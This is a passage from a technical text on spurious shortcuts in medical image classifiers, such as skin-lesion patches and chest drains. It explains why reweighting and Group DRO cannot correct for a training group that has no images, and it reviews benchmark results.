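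Yang and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the validation images exist but nobody has recorded which group they belong to. In that case one can still compute the accuracy of each class and keep the model whose worse class does best. With two classes this means maximizing

$$\min(\text{sensitivity},\ \text{specificity}).$$

They compared several such rules with an oracle that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. These are the average shortfalls over six datasets, in percentage points:

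| Rule for choosing the model | Shortfall in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 2.7 |
| Highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in the worse class | 5.1 |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Selecting a model by overall accuracy worked especially badly on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, where it led to a 31-point drop. Overall accuracy favors models that do well on the larger class, and in medical data the smaller class is often the sick patients. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a usable selection rule, and it needs no extra labeling because every dataset already has class labels.

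Its success on those six datasets doesn't carry over fully to an empty group. All six have images in every group, so a model that fails on a small group loses a little accuracy in that group's class. ISIC has no images of patched cancers, so a model can fail on all such cases without losing any accuracy there. The benchmark also includes three datasets where some attributes are missing from the training data, but none of them is among the six.

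The rule can even favor a model that relies on the shortcut, because patched benign lesions raise specificity. The worst-class accuracy of Nauta and colleagues' classifier is 75.0 percent on the full test set and 53.7 percent without the patched images. Leaving patched images out of the validation set is therefore a sensible precaution that keeps the patch from raising a model's score. However, two models with the same score on unpatched lesions may still classify patched cancers quite differently.

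The alternative is to build the group for validation as well, as Le and colleagues did in 2023 with 60 pasted images. An accuracy of 65 percent measured on 60 images has a standard error of about 6 points, so small differences between settings can't be distinguished from noise. A more basic worry is that tuning may select a model that handles one particular kind of edit, if the validation and test images come from the same pasting procedure. Penzel and Denzler kept their patches separate from the training data. Keeping validation and test patches separate in the same way would reduce this risk, though the cut edges would still look alike.

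Balanced validation data also provides information about the missing group, which can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Le and colleagues give the example of Waterbirds, whose validation set has equal numbers of each bird on land and water. Retraining the last layer on class-balanced images from the training set gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.5 percent, while another team that drew such images from the validation set reached 92.6 percent. The pruning method of Le and colleagues needs no group labels for tuning, so it suits a developer who doesn't know that a group is missing. Comparing it with methods tuned on a constructed group puts it at a disadvantage.

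### Colored dots and multimodal models

Large multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in text. A user can show one a photograph of a mole and ask whether it is malignant, without training the model further. Outsiders usually can't inspect the huge collections these models learn from, so they can't count the images in each group to find empty ones. One of the few tests left is to edit images and check whether the model's answer changes.

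Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, first searched for likely shortcuts. They used a second model to score how well each of some 20,000 words and medical terms matched each skin image. From these scores they estimated the direction in the multimodal model's internal activity that corresponded to each term, and then how much a small shift in that direction would raise the probability of "malignant". "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) ranked near the top. The images that best matched these terms mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy.

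To check this suspicion, the team made skin images with an image generator, some of light skin and some of dark, all without any lesion. They added four purple dots to each image at random positions. They then asked OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to complete a sentence about whether the lesion was benign or malignant. The outcome was the change in the average log-probability of the word "malignant":

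$$\Delta=\overline{\log P(\text{malignant})}_{\text{dots}}-\overline{\log P(\text{malignant})}_{\text{no dots}}.$$

In one version, the model received only the test image, while in the other it first received 16 images of real lesions with their diagnoses. Of these, 4 were malignant and 12 benign, balanced between light and dark skin. Without the examples, the dots raised the predicted malignancy for both skin types. With them, the effect persisted on dark skin but disappeared on light skin. This matched the pattern predicted from the analysis of the model's internal activity. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may be distributed differently across skin types in the example images.

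These dots have the opposite effect from the ISIC patches. A colored disc beside a mole makes a network trained on SONIC images more likely to predict "benign", but makes a model that has learned to associate colored dots with biopsies more likely to predict "malignant". Pasting tests should therefore count prediction changes in both directions.

Because the test images contain no lesion, a dot can't cover anything important, and any change in the model's output must come from the dot. But without lesions, the experiment can't measure sensitivity. It also tracks only the probability of the word "malignant", so a rise doesn't show that the model would have chosen that word over "benign". The model tested, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, is far weaker than current multimodal models. The team picked it because it reproduced an odd behavior that earlier work had found in a commercial model, whose accuracy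 improved on dark skin and worsened on light skin once it saw examples. The team's search for shortcuts needs access to a model's internals, but the dot test needs only output probabilities, so others could repeat it on any model that provides them.

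## Why reweighting and Group DRO cannot reach an empty group

Researchers can use pasted patches to measure how a classifier treats malignant lesions with patches, but this doesn't change how the classifier was trained. Reweighting and Group DRO, the standard remedies for a group that a classifier handles badly, change training by giving that group's images more influence, so they can't help a group that has no images.

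In the 2023 training split of Le and colleagues, for example, 46 percent of the 14,445 benign images have a patch, and none of the 1,914 malignant images do. The group sizes below are approximate because the 46 percent is rounded.

| Group | Images | Share of the training set | Inverse-frequency weight | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 7,800 | 47.7% | 2.1 | 33.3% |
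| Benign with patch | 6,645 | 40.6% | 2.5 | 33.3% |
| Malignant without patch | 1,914 | 11.7% | 8.5 | 33.3% |
| Malignant with patch | 0 | 0% | 16,359 ÷ 0 | 0% |

### A weight with nothing to multiply

The reweighted loss is a sum over images, which one can sort by group:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\sum_{g:\,n_g>0}\frac{n_g\,w_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

No image belongs to the "malignant with patch" group, so the group's weight does not appear in the weighted loss, and changing it has no effect on training. The inverse-frequency rule is undefined for this group because it divides by the number of images, which is zero. Sampling each group with equal probability also fails, because this group has no images to draw.

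Under the formula, a single malignant image with a patch would get a weight of 16,360, and its group would make up a quarter of the total. Removing that image would reduce the group's share to zero. One image may not teach a network much, but it would at least produce a large loss whenever the network classified it as benign.

Defining the groups differently doesn't help either. Heo and colleagues put all malignant images into one group, which avoids the division by zero but adds no information about malignant lesions with patches.

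Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, describe the problem in terms of probabilities. They write z for a combination of attributes, such as a diagnosis and a patch status, and R(z) for a model's expected loss on images with that combination. Ordinary training minimizes

$$\sum_z p(z)\,R(z),$$

where p(z) is how often the combination occurs in training. What matters to a clinic is the same sum with q(z), the frequency among its own patients. If p(z) is zero and q(z) is not, the clinic's sum contains a term that the training objective lacks, and the best model for one need not be the best for the other.

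### The patch stays a perfect sign

Reweighting works on Waterbirds because it breaks the link between the background and the bird. With equal weight on all four groups, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background alone no longer helps to predict the label. With three groups, no choice of positive weights can do this. The weighted share of malignant images among those with a patch is

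$$P_w(\text{malignant}\mid\text{patch})=\frac{w_{mp}\cdot 0}{w_{mp}\cdot 0+w_{bp}\cdot 6{,}645}=0,$$

where $w_{mp}$ and $w_{bp}$ are the weights of malignant and benign images with a patch.

Inverse-frequency weights even strengthen the overall correlation between patch and diagnosis, from about −0.30 in the original split to −0.50. This is because each of the three groups gets a third of the weight, so half of the benign weight is on patched images, while no malignant image has a patch. The correlation can reach zero only if the patched images or the malignant images get no weight at all, which amounts to deleting them, and without malignant images there would be nothing to classify.

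A formula from Yang and colleagues shows why evidence from the lesion can't make up for this. They divide what an image shows into core features c, which belong to the disease, and an attribute a, such as the patch. The probability of a label y is then a product of three factors:

$$P(y\mid c,a)=\frac{P(c\mid y)}{P(c)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,c)}{P(a\mid c)}\cdot P(y).$$

The left factor measures how strongly the lesion's appearance indicates the label, and P(y) is how common the label is. For a malignant lesion with a patch, the middle factor is zero in the training data, so the product is zero however malignant the lesion looks. Balancing the classes changes P(y), but the product stays zero.

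Using the patch also lowers the network's training loss. Suppose a benign mole photographed with a patch looks slightly suspicious, so that the lesion alone would justify a malignancy probability of 0.2. A network that ignores the patch has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, on this image, while one that treats the patch as proof of a benign lesion has a loss close to zero. No training image penalizes that rule, because none shows a malignant lesion with a patch.

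### Two classifiers with the same training loss

Hypothetical classifier A gives every lesion with a patch a malignancy probability of 0.01, whatever the lesion looks like. Hypothetical classifier B uses only the lesion's appearance, and it also gives the patched benign moles a probability of 0.01 because they look harmless. For simplicity, each classifier gives the same probability to all images in a group.

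| Group | Malignancy probability, A | Malignancy probability, B | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Benign with patch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Malignant without patch | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Malignant with patch | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.61 | 0.22 |

A and B both have an average training loss of 0.137. Under inverse-frequency reweighting, the three group losses add up to 0.456 for both. The Group DRO objective, the largest of the three, is 0.223 for both. None of these methods can distinguish A from B, although A misses every cancer with a patch and B classifies them as it does other cancers. Even a few images in the fourth group would distinguish them, since its mean loss would be 4.61 for A and 0.22 for B.

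Classifier B is a generous assumption because some of the patched moles are probably hard to recognize as benign without the patch. When Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of benign images, their classifier called about a fifth of those lesions malignant. Suppose a classifier C also looks only at the lesion but gives the patched moles a 0.10 probability of malignancy. Its average loss is 0.175 and its reweighted sum is 0.552, so ERM and reweighting both favor A, the dangerous classifier. The Group DRO objective is still 0.223 because the patched moles are not the worst group, so Group DRO neither encourages nor discourages using the patch here.

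With a tie like this, the result depends on which rule the network learns most easily, probably the patch. The heavy penalty on large parameters and the early stopping that Group DRO needs may make this worse. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds, both settings made plain ERM rely more on the background. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0 percent with ordinary settings to 21.3 percent with the heavy penalty and 6.7 percent with early stopping. Group DRO avoided this drop because it had images of waterbirds on land, but an empty group has no images to counter the effect.

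### The overlap condition

Reweighting is a form of importance weighting, a general method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in a clinic, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q}{P}\,\ell\right].$$

Images that are more common in the clinic than in the training set get a weight above one, and images that are rarer get a weight below one. The equation holds only if every kind of image that occurs in the clinic also has some chance of occurring in the training data:

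$$Q(x,y)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P(x,y)>0.$$

This is the overlap condition, and an empty group violates it as soon as a clinic sees one such patient. Sagawa and colleagues write the relation in the other direction, from weights to target: training with weights w on the distribution P amounts to training on a target distribution proportional to wP, which is zero wherever P is zero.

Suppose a clinic puts a patch beside half of its lesions regardless of diagnosis, and 11.7 percent of the lesions are malignant, as in the training split. Then about 5.9 percent of its images show a cancer with a patch. The clinic's expected loss is

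$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\underbrace{\sum_{g:\,n_g>0}Q(g)\,L_g}_{\text{training data can estimate this}}+\;0.059\,L_{mp},$$

where $L_{mp}$ is the mean loss on cancers with a patch. For both A and B, the part under the brace is 0.12. The missing term adds 0.27 for A, which more than triples its loss, and 0.01 for B. The clinic's overall accuracy would suffer by at most 5.9 percentage points if it used A instead of B, and a large archive's average could easily hide that. But A would miss half of the clinic's cancers because of their patches.

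### The mixtures that Group DRO considers

Group DRO's candidates for the worst case are the mixtures of the training groups:

$$\mathcal Q=\Bigl\{\sum_{g}q_g\hat P_g:\;q_g\ge 0,\;\sum_g q_g=1\Bigr\}.$$

$\hat P_g$ is the distribution that picks one of the group's training images at random. Malignant images with a patch have probability zero under the distributions of all three observed groups, so they also have probability zero under every mixture of them, including the worst one, which can consist entirely of malignant lesions without a patch. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) makes this restriction part of the definition by requiring "given, nonempty groups".

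Sagawa and colleagues also propose a version of Group DRO that accounts for how poorly small groups generalize. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's mean loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. For an empty group, this term is infinite. Because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters, it is infinite for both A and B and can't favor one over the other.

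A broader set of candidate distributions could in principle contain the missing images. Chen and colleagues describe sets that include every distribution within a certain transport distance of the data, which is how far the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into another. With a large enough distance, such a set would include cancers with patches, because a patch changes only some of the pixels, but it would also include countless images with equally large changes that no camera would produce. Sagawa and colleagues chose mixtures of groups to avoid this problem, since very general sets can lead to models trained for implausible worst cases. Someone would have to specify what a patch looks like to make the set include patches and little else, which is close to pasting a patch into the images.

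Some methods find the groups without artifact labels. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, train an ordinary network, cluster the images in each class by the network's internal features, and give more weight to clusters that are small and have a high loss. On the CelebA faces, this raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair from 41.0 to 82.5 percent, while Group DRO reached 87.9 percent with the true labels. Because the clusters consist of training images, clustering can find a small unlabeled group but not one that is missing from the dataset.

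### One weight update, by hand and in code

Group DRO adjusts its group weights during training, but a single update shows why this doesn't correct for a missing group. The example starts with a weight of one third on each observed group and zero on the empty one, uses a step size of 0.5, and assumes the group losses in the table. The update multiplies each weight by a factor of exp(0.5 × loss), and the last column gives the weights after rescaling.

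| Group | Old weight | Loss | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant without patch | 0.333 | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.495 |
| Benign without patch | 0.333 | 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.272 |
| Benign with patch | 0.333 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.234 |
| Malignant with patch | 0 | none | – | 0 |

The Group DRO update only multiplies weights, so a weight that starts at zero stays at zero. The public code in *algorithms/groupDRO.py source* handles empty groups by giving them a starting weight of zero. It sets all group weights to zero, changes those of the groups that occur in the training set to one, and divides by the total.

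Another program might give each of the four groups a starting weight of 0.25 and record a loss of zero for the group without images. With the losses above, the empty group's weight would fall to 0.18 after one update and, if the losses stayed the same, to about one ten-millionth after twenty. This weight would multiply a loss of zero, so it would add nothing to the training step. Its only effect would be to make the early steps somewhat smaller, because the other weights would add up to less than one.

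The code library GOOD takes a third approach and gives weights only to groups that have images in the current batch. This also prevents a numerical error, because most software returns "not a number" for the mean loss of an empty group, and dividing the weights by their sum would spread that value to all of them.

All three versions train the network on the same three groups. For malignant images with a patch, they differ only in how the program avoids an error.

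### Why the remaining groups still matter

Reweighting and Group DRO can still change how a network classifies images from the empty group, because what it learns from the other groups carries over. Mahajan and colleagues give an example in which the size of this change can be calculated.

One example uses four groups of points in a plane, centered at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The points scatter around each center with a standard deviation of one in both directions. Training includes only the first three groups. An ordinary classifier learns three regions, one for each group it has seen, and misclassifies points from the fourth.

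To adapt this to skin lesions, let the horizontal coordinate be the lesion's appearance, with malignant lesions centered at −1, and let the vertical coordinate be the artifact, with patches centered at −1. The missing group is then "malignant with patch". If $d_g$ is the distance from a point to the center of group g, the best possible classifier for a given set of group weights $q_g$ gives the malignancy probability

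$$P(\text{malignant}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{g\ \text{malignant}}q_g\,e^{-d_g^2/2}}{\sum_{g}q_g\,e^{-d_g^2/2}}.$$

The table shows this probability at the center of the missing group. In the last column the artifact is easier to recognize because its two values are centered at 3 and −3.

| Group weights in training | Faint artifact | Clear artifact |
|---|---|---|
| The proportions in the split of Le and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.00000003 |
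| Equal weight on the three observed groups | 0.47 | 0.0000001 |
| No weight on benign with patch, equal weight on the other two | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Equal weight on all four groups, if images of the fourth existed | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a faint artifact, equal weights raise the malignancy probability from 0.20 to 0.47. The increase occurs because malignant images now make up a third of the total instead of an eighth, which makes the classifier more likely to call any image malignant. None of it comes from information about cancers with patches. With a clear artifact, equal weights make no practical difference.

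The third row is the exact Group DRO solution for this example. A classifier that uses only the lesion has the same mean loss on all three observed groups. Using the artifact would lower the loss on benign lesions with a patch, but it would raise the average loss on the other two groups, and so the largest group loss. The solution therefore gives no weight to the patched group, and the classifier happens to treat the missing group correctly.

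But this solution is fragile. With a clear artifact, a weight of 0.001 on the patched benign group lowers the malignancy probability at the missing center from 0.88 to about 0.00006. The exact solution also depends on unpatched points in the patched region, six standard deviations from their own center, and a training set of ordinary size would contain none. A real colored patch is probably even clearer, since an image either contains the disc or doesn't. Group DRO would then have no data from which to learn how to classify a patched lesion that looks malignant.

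The example does suggest that Group DRO might help when the artifact is hard to recognize or the network hasn't come to rely on it strongly. In those cases, it may beat ERM without any images from the empty group.

### Deleting a group on purpose

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on standard benchmarks. For each group in turn, they removed all of its images from the training and validation sets, left the test set unchanged, and trained each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) averaged over these experiments, alongside worst-group accuracy when no group is missing. All figures are means over three training runs.

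| Dataset | ERM, all groups | ERM, one deleted | Group DRO, all groups | Group DRO, one deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 | 43.0 | 87.3 | 42.3 |
| CelebA (hair color) | 52.0 | 39.0 | 91.0 | 67.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 63.0 | 60.5 | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.0 | 7.5 | 57.0 | 34.3 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 61.0 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 61.6 |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO dropped 45 points and lost its advantage over ERM. The remaining 0.7-point difference is well within Group DRO's standard error of 2.6 points. On MetaShift, its lead shrank from about 18 points to 3. But on CelebA it was still almost 29 points ahead of ERM, and on MultiNLI it went from 11 points behind to 27 points ahead.

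These leads probably arise because deleting one group leaves the imbalance among the others. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. This group remains in three of the four experiments, and ERM gives it less than two percent of the weight in most cases. Group DRO raises its weight and can improve its accuracy considerably. If blond men would otherwise have been the worst group, worst-group accuracy rises, even if the method does nothing for the deleted group.

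Averaging over the deleted groups also combines different situations. Deleting the 56 waterbirds on land gives the same pattern as in ISIC, where one background occurs only with one class, in this case landbirds. Deleting the 3,498 landbirds on land removes almost three quarters of the training set and reverses the shortcut, because all the remaining birds on land are waterbirds. A low average shows that missing groups do damage, but not how much Group DRO would lose in a dataset with the ISIC pattern.

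Part of the drop may also come from model selection. The researchers removed the group from the validation set too, so they couldn't select settings that worked well for it. The 45-point drop on Waterbirds therefore can't be attributed to the training method alone. Someone with only the ISIC archive would have the same problem selecting settings.

The three remaining groups still contain useful information. Two other methods in the comparison, which correct a network's outputs for how often each group occurs, had a worst-group accuracy of about 75 percent on Waterbirds with one group deleted. Mahajan and colleagues also developed a method that infers the missing group from the others. Other methods may therefore succeed where Group DRO fails, but they need another source of information or an added assumption to replace the missing images.

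ISIC has less imbalance left to correct. Benign lesions without a patch, from which a network can learn that a lesion without a patch can be harmless, already make up almost half of the training set. The only small group with images is "malignant without patch". Giving it more weight should mainly make the classifier call more lesions malignant, much as lowering the decision threshold would.

### Unseen attributes

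Yang and colleagues gathered further evidence in their benchmark of 20 methods. They use the term attribute generalization for cases in which an attribute never occurs with a label in training but does occur with it in testing:

$$p_{\text{train}}(a\mid y,c)=0,\qquad p_{\text{test}}(a\mid y,c)>0.$$

Cancers with a patch fit this definition. To find out which part of a network benefits from balancing, the team divided each network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They balanced the training of one part at a time and compared worst-group accuracy with that of ERM. These are the changes in percentage points:

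| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute correlated with the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Unequal class sizes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the final classifier helped a lot with correlated attributes and unequal classes, but neither kind of balancing helped with unseen attributes.

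The size of this effect may not carry over to ISIC. Three of the benchmark's datasets have unseen attributes, and only NICO++ has the attribute labels needed to count its groups. It has 60 classes of objects in six kinds of surroundings, and its smallest group has no training images. In the other two, ImageNetBG and Living17, the test images may differ from the training images in ways that don't appear in any training class. That is a harder problem than in ISIC, where the training images include thousands of patches, though only beside benign lesions.

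In its main comparison, the team also withheld the attribute labels, so Group DRO could only treat whole classes as groups. Its worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was 31.1 percent, against 35.0 percent for ERM. When Mahajan and colleagues gave Group DRO the labels on this dataset, it reached 36.7 percent, against 35.3 percent for ERM, so a lack of labels doesn't explain the poor result. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between training runs.

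### Group DRO on the three ISIC groups

Heo and colleagues trained a small network with Group DRO on ISIC images, using the three non-empty groups. The average in the table is the mean of the accuracies on benign and malignant lesions, in percent.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 66.6 | 58.5 |

Compared with ERM, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 10.7 points. ERM was least accurate on benign lesions without a patch. Group DRO must have improved on that group, because even its own worst group had higher accuracy than ERM's. The drop in average accuracy must therefore have come from malignant lesions, benign lesions with a patch, or both. This trade-off is much worse than the one on Waterbirds with all four groups.

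Heo and colleagues included Group DRO only as a baseline. They call the comparison unfair to Group DRO because the methods they compare it with use a mask of the patch in each image. They also point out that group methods assume enough images from each group, which may be unrealistic in medical imaging.

In the same study, Group DRO raised average accuracy on Decoy-MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, from 15.1 to 64.1 percent. The gain is surprising because every training image has a patch of color beside the digit that gives away the label, and the groups were only the ten digits. One possible explanation is how the team chose its settings. The validation images had colors that matched the wrong digits, combinations that the training set lacked, so the team could pick a version of the network that relied less on color.

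The ISIC experiment, by contrast, had no cancers with a patch in its validation or test images, so a network that calls every such cancer benign could still have produced the 58.5 percent.

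## Groups with only a few images

Suppose an archive had five photographs, rather than none, of malignant lesions with a patch. Reweighting and Group DRO could then give the group more weight, but everything a network could learn about such lesions would come from those five images.

### Five images against 8,000

The training split discussed above has roughly 8,000 benign lesions without a patch. Compared with an image in a group of 8,000, each of the five images here gets 8,000 ÷ 5 = 1,600 times the weight under inverse-frequency weighting. If the program instead draws from both groups equally often, the network trains on each of the five images 1,600 times for each pass through the 8,000.

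The group's accuracy also becomes hard to measure. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n images is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table uses a true accuracy of 80 percent. Its last row shows how the group's mean loss changes when one image has a loss of 4 instead of 0.2.

| | 5 images | 8,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight of one image | 1,600 | 1 |
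| Standard error of the accuracy | 17.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Effect of one atypical image on the mean loss | +0.76 | +0.0005 |

Even five correct answers out of five are weak evidence of high accuracy, since a classifier with a true accuracy of 55 percent would get all five right in about one sample out of 20.

The atypical image might show a lesion half hidden by hair, or a benign lesion with the wrong label. It raises the small group's mean loss from 0.2 to 0.96, which could easily make this the worst group. Group DRO would then keep increasing the group's weight because of one image. If the label is wrong, the extra weight pushes the network to fit the wrong label.

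Five images also can't show all the ways malignant lesions with patches vary. Shen and colleagues address this with a version of Group DRO that guards against variation within a group. It shifts the network's internal representation of each training image by up to a given radius, in the direction that raises the loss most. An earlier rule made the radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group, so it would be 40 times larger for the group of five than for the group of 8,000. Shen and colleagues call this rule heuristic and instead learn each group's radius from held-out images. Holding out any of the five images would leave even fewer for training.

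### Memorization

A large network can memorize five images from details that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the position of a hair. The loss on those images then falls almost to zero, so multiplying it by 1,600 makes little difference.

The same thing happened with much larger groups in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, which is why Group DRO needed a stronger penalty on large parameters or early stopping. The team increased the penalty from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In a separate experiment, they kept the default penalty and stopped training early. These are Group DRO's worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

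| | Default settings, long training | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | no improvement | 77.7 |

When a network can't fit every training image, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7 percent of the training images in its worst group, while Group DRO correctly classified 97.5 percent.

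Even with the penalty, group DRO's accuracy on waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 training images, was 15.4 points lower on new images than on the training images. The gap for the largest group was 1.0 point.

### Adjusting for group size

To compensate for the larger drop in small groups, Sagawa and colleagues used a size adjustment, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's mean loss so that Group DRO reaches a lower training loss on small groups. Together with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. The best constant for Waterbirds was C = 2. At C = 4, results improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

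The term grows quickly as groups become very small. With C = 2, it is 0.02 for 8,000 images, 0.27 for 56, 0.89 for five and 2 for a single image. If the network has memorized the five images, their loss is zero, but their adjusted loss is still 0.89. The mean loss on the group of 8,000 could then rise to 0.87 before it affected the objective. That is worse than guessing, since a classifier that gives every lesion a 50 percent probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With C = 2, this can happen for any group of seven images or fewer.

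A smaller constant C avoids this, but developers choose C by worst-group accuracy on validation images, and a handful of images is too few to measure that accuracy reliably. For an empty group, the term is infinite whatever the model does. The adjustment is therefore useful for groups with dozens or hundreds of images, but not for a group with five.

### Why no single number is enough

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues suggests that a group's size is a poor predictor of how well a network will do on it. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent when the methods are given every example's group. The worst group isn't always the smallest one. In MIMICNotes, the model predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die. The last three datasets consist of chest X-rays.

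| Dataset | Smallest training group | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| MIMICNotes | 676 (4.2%) | 18.7 | 72.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 7,846 (2.6%) | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| CheXpert | 506 (0.3%) | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| CXRMultisite | 574 (0.2%) | 0.0 | 19.3 |

CheXpert and CXRMultisite have smallest groups of similar size, but Group DRO's results on them are 55 points apart. In CheXpert, the groups combine race and sex with whether the X-ray shows any disease. Race and sex are almost unrelated to the label, so what the network learns from the large groups also works for the small one. In CXRMultisite, the network learns a rule from the large groups that fails on the small one. The same is true of Waterbirds, but a bird is probably much easier to recognize than pneumonia.

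### The 574 images in CXRMultisite

CXRMultisite is a pneumonia detection dataset that combines CheXpert, from Stanford, with MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. Yang and colleagues selected the images so that 90 percent of those with pneumonia came from one hospital and 90 percent of those without it came from the other.

Yang and colleagues probably swapped the two hospitals in their description, so the table calls them A and B. They describe most of the healthy patients as coming from CheXpert, but the largest group has 299,089 training images, and CheXpert has only 224,314 images in total, according to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022). Yang and colleagues list only the sizes of the largest and smallest groups. The other two sizes follow from ERM's results, because it classified every test image as healthy and was right 98.3 percent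 of the time.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia | 299,089 | about 33,300 |
| Pneumonia | 574 | about 5,200 |

Even at hospital B, only about 13 percent of the images show pneumonia, so "healthy" is the safer guess at both hospitals. ERM's score of zero therefore comes from both the rarity of pneumonia and the hospital shortcut.

The next table gives the results in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs for the worst group. DFR stands for deep feature reweighting, done here with group-balanced images. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if all four groups were the same size, in which case random guessing would score 50.

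| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 19.4 ± 7.9 | 56.7 |
| Group DRO | 84.0 | 19.3 ± 13.7 | 55.9 |
| DFR | 79.3 | 22.2 ± 9.9 | 55.5 |

The three remedies lost 10 to 19 points of average accuracy and did only slightly better than random guessing across the four groups. The differences between the remedies are well within the variation from run to run. These figures are optimistic, because Yang and colleagues picked each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set.

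Sampling every group equally often has the same effect on average as reweighting, but here it reached a worst-group accuracy of only 1.1 percent. With the benchmark's default batch size and 20,000 training steps, the network would train on each of the 574 images about 940 times, compared with about six times under ordinary sampling. Memorization may well explain the difference.

The usual measures can be misleading. Balanced softmax, which adjusts for how common each class is, had an accuracy of 90.0 percent when each class counted equally, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.5 percent. A network would get almost exactly the same scores by calling every image from hospital B pneumonia and every image from hospital A healthy. ERM's AUC of 0.93 is no more reassuring, since ranking the images by hospital alone would give 0.90.

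The benchmark's main table has much higher worst-group accuracies for CXRMultisite, including 50.1 percent for ERM and 59.2 percent for Group DRO. The table covers the setting where the hospital is unknown, which should be harder. ERM doesn't use hospital labels in training, so the difference between its two results, 0.0 and 50.1 percent, suggests that the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing.

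Label errors could make such a small group even less useful. If 0.1 percent of the healthy images from hospital A were mislabeled as pneumonia, about 300 of the 574 images would actually be healthy.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A chest drain is a tube that removes air or fluid from around a lung. Networks that detect a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can use the drain as a shortcut and then do worse on untreated patients.

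*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on NIH-CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it missed had no chest drain, and then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set. Of these, 80 percent had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

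Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.90 to 0.60. Much of that drop comes from group size, because there are only a quarter as many cases without a drain. If the network had detected the same share of them and produced the same number of false positives, precision would still have fallen to about 0.69.

These figures cover only two of the four groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points out that NIH-CXR14 has no drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax. We therefore can't tell from the labels how many of these patients have a drain. Without such labels, a group can be nearly empty and nobody may notice.

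Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on CheXpert. Two data science students labeled images until they had 300 of a pneumothorax with a drain. The team then built three test sets from each collection and measured the AUC, shown here in percent for networks trained on 24,000 images:

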